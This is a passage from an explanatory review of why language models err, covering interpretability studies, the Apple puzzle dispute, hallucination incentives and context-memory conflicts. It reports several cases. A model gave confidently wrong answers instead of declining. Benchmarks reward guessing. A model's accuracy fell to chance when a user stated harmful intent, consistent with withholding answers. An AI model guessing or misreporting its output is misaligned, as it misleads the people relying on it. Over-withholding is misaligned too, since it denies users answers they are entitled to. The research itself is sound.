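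Ablating the heads may have side effects, because they may also serve other functions, and Jin and colleagues did not measure what the models lost. Assigning each head a fixed role may also be too simple. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding by Li and colleagues that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. If so, the competition would still be real, but turning off the same few heads would not resolve it in every document.

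### Abstract roles

The mechanisms so far deal with particular words and facts, but applying a rule to new material requires something more abstract. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences that followed an ABA or ABB pattern. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", the model should continue "button green" with "button". The researchers chose the words at random so that no familiar phrase could help, and the model still got 95% right.

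They describe three kinds of attention heads that work in sequence. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads represent each word by its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads in later layers find the word with that role in the current example. The middle step resembles ordinary induction, but mostly different heads perform it.

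Yang and colleagues separated a word from its role by writing pairs of prompts in which the same word served as A in one prompt and B in the other. Patching the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer that the other pattern required. They then ablated heads of each of the three kinds, starting with the most important, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had ablated nearly all of the heads.

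This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only match surface features. However, the representations of roles contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why a problem's content affects how well models reason about it. The researchers patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment provides less evidence about why the model fails than about how it succeeds.

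*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies small networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks trained with few words and few rules relied on simple statistics at first and developed symbolic mechanisms later in training. Relying on shallow patterns and following rules may therefore be successive stages in the same network. A large model could have reached the later stage for common kinds of problems while still using shortcuts for others.

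### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Combining facts requires an intermediate result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", but it could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin without identifying the state.

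Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In this replacement, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this chain in Claude itself, they suppressed the Dallas features, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

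The model also had a shortcut that contributed to "Austin" without the intermediate step. Both routes lead to the right answer here, but they could give different answers if a document placed Dallas in another state. The travel-policy question needs a similar chain, from the employee's grade in her contract to the limit in the policy, although its facts would come from the context rather than the weights. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

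### Why a probe is not enough

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work. An easier method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. A researcher could record the activity while a model processes hundreds of travel policies, then train a probe to predict the dinner limit in each policy. If the probe succeeds on new policies, the activity contains information about the limit.

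That success might owe something to the probe itself, since a flexible classifier can learn associations that the model never computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a high score means that the probe is good at memorising. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

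$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe's score of 95% on the real task would be weak evidence about the model if the probe also scored 90% on the control, but much stronger evidence if it scored 40% on the control.

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information, because a network can carry a signal that has no effect on its answer. An intervention tests this directly. If changing the representation of the limit from €50 to €30 changes the answer to match, the model was using that representation. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer or the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

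### When an agent's actions don't follow from what it represents

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined probes and interventions to study an agent that sometimes chose bad moves. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model, navigating a 9-by-9 grid described in text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Every prompt included the full map and stated whether the agent had the key. The main analysis covered 3,194 decisions.

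Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy, in situations they had not been trained on. They identified the model's exact location only 34.8% of the time but came within one square 95.5% of the time. All of these figures were lower after the reasoning.

The researchers also estimated how much the agent valued each situation from the moves it made. They defined the belief-action gap $R$ for a move $a$ as

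$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the probability that the probes assign to each possible situation $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the situation after move $a$, and $g$ is its estimated value. The gap is zero when no other move has a higher expected value, given what the probes recover. With written reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes recovered the situation less accurately. This suggests that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with the information it had.

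In new cases, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Part of the fall in $R$ could therefore come from a better estimate of the agent's values.

Okcu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They interrupted the model's reasoning to make it choose a move, and separately asked it six questions about its current situation in the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards the wall anyway.

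Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice often changed its preferred move. It did so in every case where the model gave the move it eventually made a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the model's internal activity was much less effective. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction, and replacing all the activity over the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected 20.8% of choices.

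The researchers chose that site because they could read from it how settled the decision was, rather than which move the model would make. The failed edits therefore don't show that the agent ignored its own representation of the grid. Still, missing information is an unlikely explanation for the move towards the wall, because the same model could report that the wall was there.

### Many small rules and incomplete explanations

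Arithmetic suggests that language models don't always use a single mechanism for a task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they do sums with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules rather than a general procedure for adding. It classifies individual neurons by the numerical patterns they respond to, such as a range of results or certain digits. To answer 47 + 36, for example, one neuron might favour numbers in the eighties and another might favour numbers that end in 3. Together they would favour 83 without either neuron doing the addition.

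This supports the shallow-pattern view, because if the small rules give the wrong total, the network may have no correct sum elsewhere to select. But heuristics and mechanisms can differ only in degree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula also adds partial signals, and the result can be reliable when the signals agree. The important question about a wrong answer is whether any of the signals carried the right information.

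The mechanisms that researchers have traced also cover only a small part of what models do. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason was a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading models' output as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explained. Some researchers remain optimistic about explaining networks in detail. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the company Goodfire, which argues that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. When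 Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

This makes it risky to assume that a current model handles a long contract the way LLaMA handled two people and two countries, though it does not invalidate the results of the interventions on binding or on the Texas features.

### Repairing an answer without adding knowledge

If a wrong answer comes from a selection failure, researchers should be able to correct it by changing which information determines the output, without teaching the model anything new. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary example in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but when they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The statement had reduced the model's attention to the correct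 option. Suppressing a single internal feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. The model may have learned to withhold such answers rather than made an ordinary mistake, but it still had the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

The flat-rate travel policy allows a similar test. Suppose an assistant answers "€40, with a receipt". If weakening its memory heads or having it quote the relevant clause first changes the answer to "€50, no receipt", the original error was probably in selection. Neither change should produce €50 if the policy doesn't cover meals. If the assistant improves only after training on many flat-rate policies, the shallow-pattern view would better explain the error.

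## The view that tests and training explain the failures

A model can fail a test without lacking the ability the test is supposed to measure. The question may have no correct answer, or the marking scheme may give no credit for a sensible reply. A model may also lack a skill only because its training never rewarded it. People who hold this view accept that models give the reported wrong answers, but they doubt that those answers reveal a fixed limit. They can point to BERT, whose accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs rose sharply once its training data included similar pairs.

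In June 2025, a paper from Apple started the best-known argument over whether the models or the test were at fault.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
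- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping along a line.
- **River Crossing:** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target layout.

The prompt contained the rules, and a simulator checked every move. The puzzles therefore tested whether a model could apply rules it was given while the situation kept changing. An assistant handling a travel claim has to do the same on a smaller scale.

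On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the largest. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a three-pair River Crossing puzzle after about four, even though the full solution takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, an explanation that fits the shallow-pattern view. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

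### Impossible crossings and very long answers

Within days, two replies, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) and *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025), pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had included such puzzles and scored every attempt as a failure. The criticism is correct, and the revised Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. However, it attributes the change to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics" and never plainly says that the larger puzzles are impossible.

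The other main objection concerned length. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so the final list needs roughly

$$T(n)\approx 10\,(2^n-1)$$

tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed most models, but 13 need about 82,000. Apple has since removed its results for more than 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, however, and the models were already failing there. Gary Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, made this point. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of LLMs.

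The first version of Lawsen's reply avoided this problem by assuming that models must write out the whole list again after every move. This put the limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation, along with an error in the number of tokens per move. In the revised reply, Lawsen concedes that the failures come well before the token limit. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen explained that the paper was a joke that people had mistaken for a serious rebuttal.

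Lawsen's reply also describes a small experiment in which several models were asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is weak evidence of reasoning. The objection is fair, but the programs show that the models had access to a correct method, even if they could not carry out its steps themselves.

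Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through them. This explains the drop in written reasoning better than a "fundamental" limit does. But the model gave a wrong answer in the requested format instead of declining the task, which would be a serious fault in an assistant calculating someone's expenses.

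Neither reply explains the mistakes on shorter puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, in case one unlucky choice was ruining long answers, but the model still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles.

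### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Apple had not tested Gemini, so part of the improvement over Apple's results may have come from the model. The paper also wrongly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as having more solutions, although its own solvability rule shows that they have none.

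They also asked Gemini for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of it working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

A test by Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gives no sign that keeping track of the disks was the models' main difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without their reasoning modes, a tool that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. With the tool, the models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went round in loops. Each result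 comes from a single run, so the exact puzzle size at which the models fail is uncertain.

A decline in accuracy can look like a sudden loss of ability even when small errors cause it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that attention is slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies add up over a long task, and that the model picks a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, with two directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

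$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures the noise. If $r$ is 0.0001, a value chosen here for illustration, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model's method and the noise are the same throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched their formula. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model switched methods between short and long numbers. When the prompt forced the model to use one method, the formula fit its results.

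The good fit does not prove that noisy attention is the cause, because, as the researchers note, a different assumption about how errors add up fits about equally well. Their best practical evidence is that labelling each digit in a multiplication problem with its place value gave Flash higher accuracy than the more capable Pro had with an ordinary prompt. Flash already had a method for multiplying, and the labels made the relevant digits easier to find.

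So the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs never tested reasoning, and models' tendency to avoid writing very long lists explains some of the Tower of Hanoi results. These models, all from 2025, do have trouble at around eight disks. This looks more like unreliable execution than lack of a correct method, although small random errors don't easily explain the loops.

### Competence and performance

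In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model might have a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and still make a mistake at move 40. Chan gives a personal example, admitting to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves without an error and preferring to write a script. Marcus had already rejected the comparison with people in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, arguing that people often fail because they run out of memory, which doesn't excuse the failures of a computer with gigabytes of it.

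Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to measure performance separately from knowledge and planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, any errors had to come from execution.

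Nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, was completing fewer than half its runs without a mistake by turn 15. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it has a probability $s$ of getting through

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. A small improvement per step therefore makes a large difference to a long task.

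The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns and found that models made more mistakes when it contained more errors. Reasoning models did not show this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. These models date from 2025, but the gap already makes it hard to treat one generation's failures as a limit on every generation.

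The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure as a performance error. To justify the excuse, researchers need to remove the suspected obstacle and show that the same model then succeeds.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did something close to this with the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate call to a model for each move and included only the information needed for that move. It repeated each call until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

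$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a single call is right. If $p$ is 99%, a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of finishing the entire puzzle without an error. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. The system made every move correctly, and relatively small models without reasoning training were enough.

This is strong evidence that language models have the abilities needed to solve a long Tower of Hanoi. However, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, whereas someone reading a stack of company policies has to work that out themselves.

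### When logic conflicts with belief

People also do badly on some of the tests that models fail. Consider two arguments:

1. All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk.
2. All birds lay eggs. Hens lay eggs. Therefore, hens are birds.

The first argument is valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were. The second is invalid even though its conclusion is true, because its premises don't rule out other animals laying eggs. Many people judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

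*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar pattern in the language models of that time. The models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with common belief, and they did better on a well-known card puzzle when its rule described a realistic situation. These content effects resemble a context-memory conflict, in which an assistant follows the customary dinner rule instead of the one given in its context.

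People show content effects too, so a content effect does not prove that a model cannot reason. It is better evidence that the model has an ability to reason that prior beliefs can disturb. The similarity to people may also come from training. Song and colleagues note that models can pick up human biases from the text they learn from and from the people who rate their answers. None of this helps the employee who receives the wrong amount, and she has good reason to expect a machine to read a policy more carefully than a distracted colleague would.

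### Why a model might guess

Training can also encourage a model to answer when it should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most influential benchmarks work like an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such an exam, guessing a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know", even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

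Suppose that a model can correctly answer 60 questions on a 100-question exam and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Its expected score is 70 if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those 40. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore prefer one that guesses. If the exam also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's expected score falls to 40, because an average of 30 guesses will be wrong, while the other model still scores 60.

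More generally, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$E=p-\lambda(1-p)$$

Answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, any chance above zero is enough. With a penalty of three points, $p$ must be above 75%. Answering at 60% would lose 0.6 points on average, while answering at 90% would gain 0.6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in each question's instructions and setting the penalty to match.

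They add that giving a model a search tool or documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful. An assistant trained this way might well answer "€50" to a question about meals when the travel policy doesn't cover them. They want to change the main benchmarks because adding a few special tests that reward abstention would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

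The arithmetic is sound, and the argument shows that the grading encourages guessing, but it doesn't show how much of models' actual guessing the grading causes. It also does little to explain a different kind of error, in which the policy states the limit clearly and the assistant gives a different figure.

### The sceptics' reply

The shallow-pattern view could still be right even if more training fixes a failure. Marcus points out that a newer model may do better because it is better in general or because its developers trained it on that kind of problem, and outsiders can't tell which. A model that manages one task may fail a slightly different one, so people have to test everything. Anand and colleagues similarly worry that reported gains may come from the prompt, the search system or the structure of the benchmark rather than from a general improvement in reasoning.

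Suppose an assistant learns to follow flat-rate dinner policies only after training on many of them, then needs more training for flat-rate hotel policies, and more again for parking. It might eventually pass every test its developers had thought of. But needing separate training for each new setting is what we would expect from an assistant that relied on shallow patterns.

Chan doubts there is a sharp line between memorising and reasoning. A learner may first memorise examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and later find rules that work more widely. On this account, the useful question is how far the learned rules carry over. Researchers could train a model to follow unusual travel policies, then test it on unusual leases or medical guidelines. Improvement there would suggest a general skill, while improvement only on travel policies would support Marcus's view. The same question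 applies to CL-bench, a test of learning new material from the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that training transfers more widely. OpenAI presumably did not train o1 specifically to form acronyms from the second letters of words, though only OpenAI knows what the training data contained. Yet o1 was almost perfect at this task, which GPT-4 had nearly always failed.

### What each view predicts

Each of the three views can be right about different failures, and a single wrong answer is rarely enough to decide between them. The wording of a task can also affect results, such as how often a model follows a document that contradicts its training. The table gives the result that would most favour each view in each kind of test.

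| Kind of test | Shallow patterns | Unreliable use of context | Tests and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document contradicts training | Errors follow the customary rule, especially when it is very common | The model encodes the document's rule, and an intervention can make it use that rule | Errors fall when the task makes clear which source counts |
| The source lacks the answer | The model supplies the figure that such documents usually contain | The model's internal activity registers the gap, but it answers anyway | Guessing falls when wrong answers cost points |
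| A familiar problem is altered | The answer fits the original problem | The model can state the change but doesn't apply it | Many failures disappear when researchers remove faulty or ambiguous items |
| The prompt supplies new rules | Success depends on how much the rules resemble familiar ones | The model can apply each rule alone but mixes them up when there are many | Practice with some new rules helps with unrelated ones |
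| The input is long | Rare facts fail even in short inputs | The model uses a passage when it stands alone but misses it among distractors | Training on long inputs helps with new kinds of document |
| The answer needs several sources | Familiar combinations succeed and rare ones fail | The model finds each fact but fails to join them | Rewarding complete solutions also improves unfamiliar combinations |
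| Facts change along the way | The model returns to the most typical value | The model can report the update but acts on the old value | Errors fall when training rewards keeping track of changes, including in new settings |

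## When a document contradicts what the model has learned

Two influential experiments on context-memory conflicts, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training, seemed to give opposite results. Models often kept their learned answer in one experiment but nearly always gave it up in the other.

### Swapping a name in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with passages that answered them and replaced the answer in each passage with another name. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan," but the model still answered that the United States had fought Germany.

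The model was T5, a text-generating network that the researchers had trained to answer questions from passages. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly before the swap. If $p_o$ is the share of answers that keep the original name and $p_s$ the share that adopt the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

A ratio of zero means that the model never gave the original answer. T5 gave the original name up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a general set of questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news stories. Many of its other answers matched neither name. For example, when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

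Larger models relied on memory more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. T5 also relied on memory more when its training passages had often lacked the answer. This makes sense, because a model loses no accuracy by ignoring such passages. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had learned to read better in general.

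*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less reliance on memory in a system trained to read many passages together. The system's memorisation ratio was under 3.6% on Natural Questions and under 8.5% on a set of trivia questions. It also relied on memory far less than the original RAG design of Lewis and colleagues, which handles each passage separately.

### Writing a convincing passage

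Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were part of the problem. In one example, the altered text describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, so everything except the swapped name still described Washington. ChatGPT was instructed to use the text but answered "Washington D.C."

To make better contradicting passages, the researchers first asked each model a question without any document and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own passage and dropped any question on which it changed its answer, because the change meant the model had no firm answer.

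Models usually accepted these passages over what they had learned. When given two contradicting passages and no supporting ones, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% on questions about people, places and works, and GPT-4 had a ratio of 8.9%. The ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4% when the researchers supplied one passage for each answer. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, GPT-4 still kept its original answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it was stronger for well-known subjects.

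### How wrong the document is

In both experiments, the document either contradicted the model or didn't. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the document departed from the truth. It used 1,294 questions on subjects including drug dosages, sports records and news, each paired with a document containing the answer, and altered that answer by different amounts. Altered doses ranged from a tenth of the true figure to ten times it. For names, a slight change turned "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", and a comical one turned it into "Blob Lawnface".

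When the document was wrong and the model was right without it, GPT-4o adopted the error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Models followed the document less often when its error was extreme rather than subtle, and when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. In the subject where this probability had the strongest effect, each increase of ten percentage points was associated with a drop of about 4.5 points in how often models followed the document.

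The gradient is partly good sense, since a pharmacist would also doubt a leaflet that gave ten times the usual dose. But it causes errors when a surprising document is correct. The flat €50 dinner rule looks like a mistake by the standards of most expenses policies, but a company's own policy determines what it pays, whereas a leaflet can't make an overdose safe. The weight a document deserves therefore depends on the question, and none of these experiments varied that weight directly.

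### One contradiction, five tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, kept the contradiction fixed and varied the task. They started from two existing collections of questions that have more than one acceptable answer, each backed by a real passage. To find out which answer a model had learned, they asked it whether each one was correct, using several wordings because models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 177 questions for one small model and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

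Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage. The first agreed with the model's answer. The second was a plausible contradiction, taken from the real passage for the other acceptable answer. The third was an implausible contradiction, which GPT-4o produced by rewriting the agreeing passage. For example, the United States Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in the 1890s, but the rewritten passage dated this to 1752, after a purchase from the French.

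One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's stored answer is fishing, while the contradicting passage lists IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The right answer depends on the task:

| Task | Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence listing IT, medicine and the rest |
| Passage only | Use the passage and no other knowledge | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
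| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Passage and memory | Combine the two | Both answers |
| Two passages | Answer from one agreeing and one contradicting passage | Both answers |

In every task except extraction, the model wrote an explanation and then chose from four options.

On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the accompanying passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage supported the correct answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly. The 89.2% score overstates how well the model answers from memory, because the supporting passage could help it. A score with no passage would be a better baseline. Neither kind of contradicting passage offered any help, so the 38-point gap between those two scores must come from the passages' content. Although the model was supposed to ignore both kinds, the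 plausible contradictions changed many more of its answers.

The passage-only task produced the opposite error. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. Some of this drop may come from the multiple-choice format, because practice with such exams could teach a model to rule out absurd options, and here the absurd option was correct.

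Implausible passages hardly affected extraction. Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 78.4 for overlap with the right sentence when passages agreed with what it had learned, and 81.2 when they were implausible. On the passage-only task, its accuracy fell from 87.4% with agreeing passages to 41.6% with implausible ones. So it could usually find and copy the implausible statement, but often failed to base its choice on it. This is close to what a selection failure would produce, although the two tasks are scored differently.

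Sun and colleagues describe the drop on contradicting passages as universal outside extraction, but they found the opposite in one of their own checks. When they varied the wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B scored 44.8% on the passage-only task with agreeing passages and about 58% with either kind of contradicting passage. In the main experiment, the model had done much better with agreeing passages. The results for small models seem to depend heavily on the prompt.

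Many benchmarks use an LLM to grade answers, and that LLM can mark an answer wrong even when it is faithful to the document, because the document contradicts what the LLM has learned. In one case, a passage recommended dabbing motor oil on an aching tooth, and the question was whether people can treat toothache at home. The expected answer was yes. The model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o, as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, despite instructions not to check facts. On 50 answers, the judge's agreement with human markers was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human markers' agreement with each other was 0.90.

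### Changing only the instruction

A model may fail to follow a document because it hasn't been clearly told to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on five models with 100 questions, mostly about creative works such as films and books. Each prompt contained a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. One version instructed the model to use only the document, while the other instructed it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

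With the first instruction, all five models gave the false answer nearly 100% of the time. With the second, they did so at very different rates:

| Model | Followed the false document when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

No other change in the study had as large an effect. The second instruction both named the source to use and cast doubt on the document, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A warning about errors might have been enough by itself.

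These results look much better than those in *Task Matters*, where GPT-5.2 was right only a third of the time when told to ignore a plausible passage. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the tests also differ. The bare sentences used here offer no evidence for their claims, while Sun and colleagues used real passages that gave reasons and details. They also asked questions on which real sources disagree. Sources rarely disagree about who directed a film, so the model has a firmer answer to return to. An assistant that reads contracts and reports faces conditions more like those in *Task Matters*.

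Jeripity Venkata also varied what happened before the document appeared. When GPT-5.5 was given the false sentence and a question, with no instruction about sources, it followed the sentence 98.4% of the time. If it had already answered the question in an earlier turn, it followed the sentence 84.0% of the time. In that second condition, the rate was 94.6% for the most obscure subjects and 71.0% for the most famous, with fame measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. The earlier answer had to be in the conversation as the model's own turn, since telling the model in a single message that it had previously given a certain answer had almost no effect.

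### How far the older findings fit together

Jeripity Venkata argues that the conflicting studies examined three different situations. If a model sees one document, the quality of that document matters most. If its own earlier answer or a supporting passage is also in the context, how well the model learned the fact matters most. A clear instruction about which source to use can override both.

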